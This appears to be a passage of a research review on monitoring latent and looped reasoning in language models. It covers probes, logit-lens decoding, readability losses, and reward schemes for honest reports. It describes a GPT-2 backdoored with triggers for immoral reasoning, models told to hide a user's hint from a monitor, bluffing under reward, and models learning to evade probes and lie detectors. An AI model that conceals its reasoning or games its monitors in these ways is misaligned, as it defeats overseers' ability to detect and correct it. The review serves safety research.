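When a model relies on a hint in arithmetic, its answer tends to contradict its reasoning. In one example, the model writes 20 − 4 = 16 and 16/20 × 100 = 80, then gives the hinted answer, 60. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other cases. Latent models don't write their steps, but the logit lens often shows numbers from the calculation, which a monitor can compare with the answer. Adding these numbers raised the monitor's score from 0.81 to 0.89 for both latent models, close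 to the 0.92 for written reasoning.

Commonsense questions produce fewer contradictions, because a model can often find a plausible argument for whichever option the user suggested. On these questions, Ferreira and colleagues found that the written reasoning never mentioned the chosen option in 26% of cases when the model relied on the suggestion, and in 7% of other cases. To test whether the monitor depended on contradictions, they replaced the reasoning in the cases of reliance with reasoning from other, randomly chosen questions. The monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

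The decoded latents were almost entirely uninformative on these questions. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, SIM-CoT chose Fort Knox, but its decoder produced six sentences about people taking a vacation in a house. CODI's most common logit-lens tokens were words such as "typically" and "especially". Ferreira and colleagues point to earlier evidence that latent models answer such questions just as well without their latents, so there may have been little reasoning to decode. The small number of commonsense training questions may also have contributed, since the models trained on about 7,600 of them but 385,000 arithmetic problems.

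The probe scored highest in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. It doesn't depend on readable reasoning, because any effect the hint has on the answer must pass through the hidden states that produce the answer. The probe relied mostly on the answer token, but the study doesn't establish what it detects there, which could be a trace of the hint or just the difficulty of the question.

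Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found a similar advantage for probes in models that reason in text. They looked for cases where the written reasoning justified a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning detected these cases better than GPT-5-nano, which read the full reasoning. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano, so part of the signal is present before the model writes anything.

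### What step-level supervision adds

On GSM8K, SIM-CoT's step targets do not appear to make misbehaviour easier to detect. Its detection scores match CODI's with both the logit lens and the probe. SIM-CoT's own decoder helps less than the logit lens, raising the score by 0.02 over using the answer alone, compared with 0.08.

The decoder's equations are well formed but often repetitive or irrelevant. For one problem, the solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The decoder produced 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, but also 16 − 9 = 7 (twice), 16 × 2 = 32 and 24 − 8 = 16. A monitor can't easily tell which of these the model used. The logit lens may help more because it lists ten candidates for each latent, whereas the decoder outputs only one equation.

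On the commonsense questions, SIM-CoT was harder to monitor with a probe than CODI (0.78 against 0.91), and on SIQA its probe did no better than chance. In this study, step-level supervision didn't help detection. That fits Dingeto's finding that a readability loss makes only the designated content easier to decode. SIM-CoT's designated content is the steps of a standard solution, and its objective doesn't train any latent to record where the answer came from. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some latents and training them directly to reveal the behaviour an overseer cares about.

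The comparison covers one small model and one kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers deliberately trained in the reliance it examines. SIM-CoT's decoder had collapsed to stock sentences on the commonsense questions, so those results provide little evidence about what a working decoder could contribute there.

### A model with a planted motive

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tried to detect when a model reasons about doing harm while its output looks fine. This is closer to what worries overseers than taking a hint, which is a mild fault. The model is GPT-2, trained with Coconut's curriculum and no readability loss. Its training data, MoralChain, consists of 12,000 short social situations. For each one, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. The immoral reasoning considers deception and harmful options.

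Ramjee planted two triggers, which are special tokens placed in front of the situation. An arming trigger goes with immoral reasoning, and a release trigger allows the immoral reasoning to affect the output. The table shows the four conditions and how often the finished model chose the moral action on 1,000 test situations, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Triggers | Reasoning in training | Output in training | Moral outputs in testing |
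|---|---|---|---|
| None | moral | moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | immoral | moral | 91.7% |
| Release | moral | moral | 93.8% |
| Both | immoral | immoral | 12.4% |

The important case is the model with only the arming trigger, because its outputs look almost the same as with no trigger. Ramjee calls its latent state "armed" because adding the release trigger would make the output immoral. With this definition, researchers can label latent states without interpreting them.

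For each of the six latents, Ramjee trained a linear probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger, two cases in which the model's outputs differ. Ramjee then tested whether the same probe could distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with neither trigger, where the outputs of the two cases look alike.

| Latent | Accuracy, outputs differ | Accuracy, outputs alike | AUROC, outputs alike |
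|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0.651 |

The signal is strongest in the first latent, and detection is close to chance by the last. In a plot of the latents for four example situations, the armed model's latents start near those of the model with both triggers and move towards those of the model with none. Ramjee interprets this as the armed model planning harm and then suppressing it, and recommends that monitors concentrate on early latents.

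A simpler explanation is that the probe detects only a fading trace of the arming trigger, which would produce the same pattern. The arming trigger appears in the input for every positive case and no negative case, in both training and testing. Leaving the release trigger out of the second comparison stops the probe from relying on that token, but the probe could still rely on the arming trigger. A useful control would be a third trigger that appears equally often but has no connection to immoral reasoning.

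Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* shows how much it can matter to compare probes on latent states with probes on the input. Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked the way to earn the reward. Probes on the hidden state reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop. Probes on the input embeddings alone also reached 1.0, as did probes on the model before any reward training. The loops therefore added nothing to what a monitor could learn from the input.

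Ramjee also attributes the harmful outputs to the latent state, but didn't swap or remove any latents to check. Both triggers stay in the input while the model writes its output, so the model could respond to them directly, much as other Coconut models answer logic puzzles straight from the question. The experiment does show that a linear probe can separate two kinds of latent state when the outputs reveal almost nothing about which is which. The best accuracy, 89.4%, would be low for practical use. If one conversation in 1,000 were armed and the probe made errors equally often in both directions, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for each armed conversation it caught. Ramjee notes that misalignment may look different in larger models, in other latent architectures and when nobody has planted it.

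### What looped models leave out of their writing

A looped model can do more computation for each word, so its written reasoning might reveal less. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. They treat this improvement as an imperfect sign that written reasoning will be harder to monitor. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested looped models more directly in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). They varied the number of loops in two Ouro models that also reason in writing, and had a monitor read only the text.

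Their eight tasks give the model a useful cue. In five of them, the cue is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it is a condition that the model should take into account. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, flags a response if the written reasoning mentions the cue and uses it to reach the answer. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the model's success rates with and without the cue, and $f$ the share of successful answers with the cue that the monitor flags. The score for a question is

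$$R = \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{f}{R},\, 1\right)$$

$R$ estimates the minimum share of successes due to the cue. If a model succeeds in all four runs with the cue and in one of four without it, $R = 0.75$. If the monitor flags two of the four successes, its score is 0.5/0.75, or about 67%. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, so the measure counts missed cases but not false alarms.

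Each model ran with 4, 6 and 8 loops. The table compares scores at 4 and 8 loops when the prompt told the model not to reveal what drove its answer:

| Task | Ouro 1.4B, 4 loops | Ouro 1.4B, 8 loops | Ouro 2.6B, 4 loops | Ouro 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 73.6% | 57.9% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.2% | 43.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Health | 39.4% | 59.3% | 39.3% | 32.9% |
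| Safety | 10.0% | 9.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 63.4% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 59.6% |

Scores stayed between 89% and 99% on the three tasks that used a condition as the cue. Without the instruction to conceal, average scores fell by at most 2.3 points, though scores on science still fell by about 16 points in both models. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between changes in score and changes in accuracy or reasoning length.

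In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five book chapters to five students, and the prompt asked it to use the user's guess but hide this from a monitor. With four loops, the model mentioned the guess 22 times in its reasoning and discussed how to justify it independently. With six loops, it mentioned the guess six times, mostly as a check. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

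Ouro was trained with up to four loops, so running it with six or eight goes beyond its training conditions, even though its accuracy held up. A looped design by itself doesn't seem to make written reasoning less informative. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 81.4% without a concealment instruction, compared with 66.1–76.9% for six ordinary models of similar size or depth, though those models also differ in data and training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that a research model built to run with different numbers of loops wrote shorter reasoning as loops increased, but the text stayed legible and the model's scores on sabotage tests showed no upward trend.

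Wang and colleagues didn't decode Ouro's hidden states, so they leave open whether a reader could recover the user's guess from them when the text omits it. Ouro's training loss on every pass probably wouldn't help much, because it only rewards predicting the next word, and a model concealing the user's guess is about to write something else.

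## How much capability does readability cost?

Adding a readability loss to training reduces capability if it makes the model less accurate than the same model with opaque latents. The more common comparison, between latent and written reasoning, measures how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in latents, readable or not. Wei and colleagues report both comparisons for SIM-CoT, on models from GPT-2 up to 8 billion parameters.

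### SIM-CoT at four sizes

The table gives accuracy on GSM8k-Aug:

| Model | Latent method | Without decoder loss | With decoder loss | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
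| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The decoder loss raised accuracy in every row, so these figures show no loss of accuracy from making latents readable. CODI with the decoder trailed written reasoning by 2.3 points at 1B, 9.2 at 3B and 7.6 at 8B. The larger models also had about half as many latents. Latents and answer together took about 13 positions per problem at 1B and about 7 at 3B and 8B, while written solutions took 25 to 28 tokens at all three sizes. These runs therefore can't show whether the wider gap comes from model size or from having fewer latents.

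The gap also depends on the test. On three other arithmetic sets, SIM-CoT averaged 56.8% with a 1B model, against 58.8% for written reasoning. With an 8B model, SIM-CoT led by 65.2% to 62.6%. Most of that lead comes from SVAMP, where it scored 79.4% and written reasoning scored 73.1%.

The decoder's benefit to CODI is less certain than the table suggests. Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% for CODI on the 1B model, well above the 52.7% that Wei and colleagues list. Ferreira and colleagues tested the released versions of CODI and SIM-CoT and got 55.5% and 56.1%, respectively. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found nearly the same at 1B, but on GPT-2 CODI led by 43.6% to 42.2%. On the two smaller models, the decoder's effect on CODI is close to zero. The large gains are over Coconut, whose training was unstable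 without step targets.

Even an effect near zero would mean that latents can be made readable with little loss of capability. Results from other methods also suggest this: Suleymanzade and colleagues' word targets beat CODI at all four sizes, and Wei, Jiang and colleagues' CALR scored 26 points higher than an earlier system with the same number of latents. RECAP is the only method with a clear measured drawback, an increase of up to 0.20 nats in prediction loss.

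### A task where writing hurts

Ferreira and colleagues also measured accuracy without hints on commonsense questions. All the models start from Llama 3.2 1B:

| Training | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% | 62.9% |

The order on ECQA is the reverse of the order on arithmetic. Latents beat written reasoning on ECQA, but latent reasoning can't be the reason, because the model that answers directly does best. Models did worse the more closely training tied them to the written explanations.

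A likely reason is that ECQA's explanations are facts people wrote to justify an answer they had already been given, rather than steps for working it out. SIM-CoT may therefore have scored two points below CODI because making its latent states readable meant training them to express unhelpful content. The evidence is weak, though. After the later fine-tuning on hints, SIM-CoT averaged 63.4% over three runs and CODI 65.8%, but SIM-CoT's runs varied by about two points.

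### The bandwidth argument

There is a general argument that readability must cost something, and it starts from how much one step of reasoning can pass to the next. A written step picks one token from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, which conveys at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits. Chen and colleagues compare this with a vector of $d$ numbers, each precise enough to carry $B$ reliable bits:

$$N \text{ tokens: at most } N \log_2 |\mathcal{V}| \text{ bits}, \qquad K \text{ latents: at most } K d B \text{ bits}$$

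A GPT-2 token carries at most 15.6 bits. A latent has 768 numbers, so even at one reliable bit per number it could carry 768 bits, as much as 49 tokens. One argument is that if people can read only what fits into words, keeping latents readable wastes most of that capacity.

Both figures are upper limits, and a model may carry much less information than they allow. Coconut computes its latents deterministically from the question, so they add no information in this sense for someone who knows the question and the model. The extra capacity can still save later steps from recomputing earlier results.

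The argument also applies to some readability losses much more than others. If each number is one token, "3\*400=1200" is five tokens, or at most 78 bits. SIM-CoT's decoder loss trains the first latent to convey those 78 bits and does not constrain the other 690. A method that forces everything through words or codes removes that extra capacity, so it should reduce capability. Even so, Hwang and colleagues' re-encoding through sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

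Models can get some of the speed that motivates latent reasoning without giving up text. *SuperThoughts* (2026) packs each pair of reasoning tokens into one input vector. At every step, the model predicts the next two tokens, one from its usual output and one from a small added module. This halves the number of steps and still leaves a written trace.

### Several search paths in one latent

The best theoretical case for opaque latents comes from *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which proves that one latent can track many search paths at once.

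Take a small graph with the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G. The question is which of E and G can be reached from A. Let $V_c$ be the set of nodes within $c$ arrows of the start. Zhu and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer whose $c$-th latent is

$$z_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} e(v)$$

where the embeddings $e(v)$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The search starts from $z_0 = e(A)$. The first layer gathers the two ends of each arrow in one place. The second layer compares the current latent with the start of every arrow and, where they overlap, adds the node at the other end. A last step filters out noise and gives all the nodes equal weight. On this graph the latents are

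$$z_1 = \frac{e(A)+e(B)+e(C)}{\sqrt 3}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{e(A)+e(B)+e(C)+e(D)+e(E)}{\sqrt 5}$$

The arrow F→G never contributes, because neither $z_0$ nor $z_1$ overlaps with $e(F)$. The model compares $z_2$ with the two candidates. The overlap is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ for E and 0 for G, so the model answers E.

A written solution has to name either B or C after A. If it names B, it reaches D, a dead end, and has to go back. In general, the latent method needs about as many steps as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The fastest known written method for a transformer of fixed depth needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes, though Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a faster one exists. Their construction for the latent method also gives every word its own direction, which would take 50,257 dimensions for GPT-2's vocabulary, compared with the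 768 that GPT-2 has.

Small models do learn something like this. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles. It solved nearly all of them with latents, but only about 75% when it wrote out its reasoning. A twelve-layer model that wrote out its reasoning solved 83%. The two-layer model's latents were most similar to nodes on the correct path, but they were also noticeably similar to other nodes the search had just reached. The training solutions had shown only the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training produces such mixtures on the same kind of problem.

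Such a latent can still be readable, since a logit lens on $z_1$ could list A, B and C. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained latents to decode to whole sets of alternatives, and their model beat written reasoning on a search puzzle. A target that contains only a single route causes problems. Suppose the reference trace is A→C→E and a decoder has to recover C from $z_1$, which treats B and C alike. If B and C are equally likely to be the right branch, the decoder's average loss can't go below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The model can reduce this loss only by marking C as correct, which requires it to have already looked ahead to E. This kind of step target therefore rewards the model for committing to a branch before it has finished searching.

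It is unclear how much harm this does in practice. Coconut's curriculum applies a similar pressure, because the next written step names a single node. Zhu and colleagues' model still kept the alternatives, with extra weight on the correct one. When they instead used a random node at the edge of the search as the target, accuracy stayed near perfect.

### Do trained models use the extra room?

Making latent states readable can't remove a model's ability to keep several paths if ordinary latent models don't have that ability. The first large test examined soft thinking, which uses mixtures of words. The original paper, *Soft Thinking* (2025), had presented these mixtures as a way to explore many paths in parallel.

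Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested soft thinking on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the models averaged 72.1%, 80.1% and 79.2% with soft thinking, compared with 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.0% with ordinary sampling of words. To find out why, they took nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B, and compared its next prediction when given soft thinking's mixture of words, the top word alone or the second word alone. The mixture and the top word gave almost identical predictions, while the second word often gave a completely different one. Even when they set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both words appeared in the first two or three layers, and then the top word dominated.

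A model that gives 1200 a weight of 0.6 and 1600 a weight of 0.4 mostly continues as if it had written 1200. This makes monitoring easier, because reading only the top-weighted word would reveal most of what the model acts on.

Wu, Lu and colleagues' own remedy was to add random noise to the weights, so that the leading word varies as it does in ordinary sampling, and accuracy improved. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) goes further and trains soft thinking with reinforcement learning, using noise of the same type. It also restates the case for parallel paths, which rests on an approximation. If $f$ is the model's prediction of what follows, then

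$$f\Big(\sum_i p_i\, e_i\Big) \approx \sum_i p_i\, f(e_i)$$

and one pass with the mixture stands in for a separate pass with each word. This would be exact if $f$ were linear. The test with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is evidence against it, at least for models that never trained on mixtures, because the top word came to dominate instead of keeping a 60% share. Training might change that, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that it had.

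*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reached the same conclusion about soft thinking and added two reasons for it. First, QwQ-32B's mixtures leave little to explore. Their average entropy is only 0.18 nats, about that of a mixture with 96% of its weight on one word, and when several words did share the weight, they were often prepositions or punctuation marks. Second, models learn during pretraining to commit to a narrow prediction. Pythia-1B did this in its last layers even when given an even mixture of random words. The tendency grew gradually over pretraining and was absent from the same network with random weights.

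GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA scored 99.0% both with and without its latents, and the final answer already dominated the logit-lens readout at the first latent. Models trained from scratch on simplified puzzles behaved as the theory predicts. They kept the correct next node alongside the alternatives and did much worse without latents. Width mattered more than depth. At about 15 million parameters, a model with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0% (30.9% without latents), while one with twelve layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4% (70.0% without). This fits the theory, which requires enough width to keep the nodes distinct.

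The results on arithmetic are more mixed. Cui and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an improved version of Coconut's curriculum, let it take one or more steps in latents, and then sampled the rest of the solution as text 100 times. After one latent step, the samples contained an average of 28.4 different answers per problem, compared with 9.3 when the first step was text. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 82.3% of problems, against 62.2%. The latent step therefore seems to leave more options open. But the number of different answers fell to 15.8 after five latent steps, whereas a full breadth-first search would keep adding candidates. The most common answer was also no more accurate (44.2% against 44.1%). The model may simply be less certain after a latent step, so its answers vary more and some are right by luck. Sampling a written-reasoning model with more randomness would have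 been a useful control.

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision makes models rely more on their latents but narrows the range of candidates they keep. The narrowing isn't visible for SIM-CoT. With all the reasoning in latents, it produced a slightly larger number of different answers than CODI on both GPT-2 (13.6 against 13.0) and Llama 1B (7.5 against 6.4). The low figure that supports their claim, 3.2 on GPT-2, comes from CoLaR, which trains latents to match averages of several tokens' representations. The evidence that stronger supervision increases reliance on latents is better. When Cui and colleagues added overwhelming noise at the end of the latent reasoning, accuracy on Llama fell from 56.0% to 10.1% for SIM-CoT, but only from 55.6% to 27.5% for CODI. The larger drop shows that SIM-CoT relied more on its latents, and its accuracy without the noise was no lower than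 CODI's.

### When a written solution is a good target

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 one latent for every token of the written solution, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but didn't exceed it. They suspect that a model trained to imitate a trace can do no better than the trace. That is too strong as a general rule, because SIM-CoT with Coconut outperformed written reasoning on GPT-2 (44.8% against 42.7%). The answer loss also trains the latents, and they can hold more information than the step they are trained to decode into.

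The worry makes more sense if it is about the route a model takes to an answer. John's problem can also be solved by working out that each book takes 400/20 = 20 days, so three books take 60. A model that computed the 20 first would be right, but SIM-CoT's decoder loss would still penalize it because the reference trace has 1200 at that step. This hardly matters here, since both routes take two steps. It matters a great deal when the model could have found a shorter route. For example, Wu, Hu and Zhang's looped models ran out of loops on longer problems if they had learned to take exactly one step per loop.

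A written solution is therefore a good target when each step supplies something the next one needs and the model can't skip it. Grade-school arithmetic meets this condition, and writing out the steps raised the accuracy of Ferreira and colleagues' model from 25.5% to 61.9%. Designers could run the same comparison as a quick test before training latents on a set of explanations. If writing out the explanations makes a model less accurate than answering directly, as on ECQA, they are probably a bad target for latents too. For search problems, the target can be the set of open options instead of the one route that worked. Where a model may have better methods than people, designers can require particular facts to stay decodable, as RECAP does, and leave the order of the steps to the model.

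## Does readability survive pressure to hide reasoning?

A model that is readable at the end of training may not stay readable. Later training may ignore readability and let it fade. A developer may reward the model based on what a reader reports, which encourages the model to make its reasoning look good. Or someone may alter the report after the reader produces it. Only the second case puts *obfuscation pressure* on the model, meaning that training rewards it for making its reasoning harder to read.

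### Readability fades without upkeep

Dingeto took the Pythia-160M model that RECAP had trained to keep 64 words decodable, removed the heads and trained it for another 2,000 steps on web text. New probes read the model at each checkpoint:

| Steps without heads | AUC for designated words | Identifies the word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% |
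| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |
| Model that never had heads | 0.77–0.80 | 12–15% |

Nearly three quarters of the AUC advantage over the ordinary model disappeared within 250 steps. Every checkpoint had its own probes, so this isn't the probe drift that Dingeto repaired by mapping new states onto old ones. The change of data didn't cause the drop either, since it was just as large on fresh text from the original source.

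Keeping the heads in place raises prediction loss by an estimated 0.010 nats. Applying the head loss only at every tenth step takes about a tenth of the computation and left the AUC at 0.85–0.90 and identification at 89%. Dingeto didn't measure how much this schedule raises prediction loss, and each fine-tuning result comes from a single run. Restoring readability later would be slow. When RECAP first trained this model, the heads were still near chance at identifying words after 400 steps.

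Ordinary reinforcement learning can have a similar but smaller effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model as it trained on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered about half of that drop, giving a final score of 0.792.

Some information stays readable even when the reward favours false answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. The model earned reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, so it could bluff when a statement didn't follow. In the easier version of the task, a linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still recover the correct answer after the model had collapsed into bluffing.

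*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely, but the result depended heavily on the probe's training data. Probes fitted on both truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000, while probes fitted only on truthful contexts scored near zero. In truthful contexts the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe may learn to track the answer instead and then mistake true for false whenever the model lies.

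RECAP's designated words may have faded because the model's answers depended little on them. In Shapiro's looped models, the answers did depend on the intermediate names, and those names stayed decodable through 1,000 steps of training on final answers alone. This suggests that content the answer depends on lasts longer than content that only a head uses, but these experiments don't compare the two in the same model.

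### Altering the report but not the state

Dingeto also tested an adversary that puts false claims into a verbalizer's explanation while keeping its reconstruction score high. The score was almost useless for detecting these claims, because the adversary avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random false claim. A probe on the RECAP model's hidden state still flagged them with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary model.

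The probe has an advantage because it reads the state, which editing the text can't change. But the state's content must also be decodable, since the ordinary model's probe read an unchanged state too and did no better than chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words it had never designated. Even against random false claims, the AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it.

The practical lesson is to store a latent reasoning model's latents along with its decoded steps, so that an overseer can check the text with a second reader. Dingeto's test excludes models that learn to change their own states.

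### Rewarding a true report or a clean one

Suppose John's problem comes with a leaked answer. The model is right 80% of the time if it calculates and always right if it copies the leak. A reader examines the latents and reports either "calculated" or "copied". A correct answer earns 1 point, and the report can earn another 0.5.

Designers could give the 0.5 whenever the report is clean, meaning that it says "calculated". Or they could give it whenever the report is true, which they can estimate by running the problem again without the leak, as Ferreira and colleagues did with their hints. The average rewards are:

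| What the model does | Report | Reward for a clean report | Reward for a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates | "calculated" | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |
| Copies, with readable latents | "copied" | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Copies, with misleading latents | "calculated" | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |

When designers add a bonus for clean reports, hidden copying gets the highest expected reward. A larger bonus doesn't help, because calculating and hidden copying both receive it. Let $p$ be the chance that a calculation is right and $b$ the bonus. Hidden copying gets an expected reward of $1+b$ and calculating gets $p+b$, so hidden copying leads by $1-p$ whatever $b$ is.

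When designers reward true reports, a model gets the most reward for copying openly and the least for hiding it. This reward keeps the model readable without making it behave well. If designers can check for copying, they can penalize it directly and don't need the reader. Otherwise, they have only the report to go on, so penalizing reports of copying amounts to rewarding the model for saying it didn't copy. These are also the cases that make eliciting latent knowledge hard.

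The same contrast holds for losses. With $y$ for what the model really did and $g$ for the reader's probabilities,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{true}} = -\log g(y \mid z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} = -\log g(\text{calculated} \mid z)$$

If the model copies half the time and its latents don't show when it is copying, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{true}}$ averages at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}$ can still fall to zero.

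RECAP's loss rewards true reports, because its targets are facts about the text that hold whatever the model does. SIM-CoT's loss is harder to classify. Its target is always the reference trace, so it rewards a report that matches that trace even when the model copied the answer, though it wasn't designed to do this.

Real readers aren't always fooled. If misleading latents fool the reader with probability $q$, hidden copying earns $1+qb$ on average. Calculating earns more than that when

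$$b(1-q) > 1-p$$

With the numbers above, the reader has to catch more than 40% of attempts to hide copying. But $q$ and $p$ can both change during training. The model has less to gain from copying if it gets better at calculating, and more if it gets better at misleading the reader.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar calculation on rewards for answers, with no reader involved. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a program is correct. It receives a reward of $b$ for answering "correct", without any check. It receives $r$ for answering "buggy" only if it also gives a working counterexample, which it does with probability $p$. On a buggy program, training should favor the honest answer when $pr > b$. For a code model with $p = 0.735$, $r$ has to be at least 1.36 times $b$.

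Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in bluffing. In six of them, Bottman and Oblomkov also found a lower ratio at which every run ended in bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 did not, because the model became good enough at the honest task before bluffing took over. Rewarding the honest answer too much also did harm. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A large bonus for admitting to copying might likewise produce false admissions.

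### Probe rewards that improved honesty

Wehner and Fritz (2025) note in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that models trained against activation monitors have learned to evade some of them. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalizing a probe's output made language models less sycophantic. Whether such training produces honesty or evasion seems to depend on the conditions.

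Cundy and Gleave (2025) found both honesty and evasion in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's own attempts at the same prompt, some models deceived in more than 85% of cases. Others became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The effect of the detector's accuracy fits the inequality above. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses collected in advance, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

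Detectors can also flag suspicious responses for more expensive human labellers to review, as Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in those with 405 billion.

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models directly to lower the readings of probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. This is the clean-report objective. With frozen probes, it failed as expected from the example. In the harmfulness experiments, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests.

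Libon and colleagues got better results when they kept updating the probes on labelled examples. They measured honesty by whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. For Qwen3-14B, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with the best detector, with no loss of general ability. New linear probes could still detect dishonesty after training, with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

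The harmfulness results were more mixed. A probe can penalize a bad state without specifying what a good response looks like. Harmful compliance fell, but the models explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. Instead, they often changed the subject, gave empty answers or wrote disrupted text.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, protected the probe differently when training Gemma-3-12B to correct or retract its own false claims. A frozen copy of the original model processes each correction, and a probe on the copy's hidden states estimates whether the correction solves the problem. The copy also scores whether the text is legible and on topic, and the reward is the product of all these scores.

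The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model itself. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, partly because this made the model more careful afterwards, and the remaining 13 came from the claims that the corrections fixed. The model made about as many factual claims per response as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't reduce false claims by saying less. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own states as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues ran 360 training steps and acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probe with more training.

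A frozen copy works in this setting because the corrections are text, so the trained model can change what the copy computes only by writing different words. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps never become words, so a copy that received only the final text would miss them. If the copy also received the latents, the trained model could change what the copy computes by reshaping them. The protection therefore doesn't carry over directly to latent reasoning models, which most need a reader.

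### The dispute over training on internal signals

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known arguments against training on internal signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that penalizing a detector's readings selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need interpretability tools to detect misbehavior.

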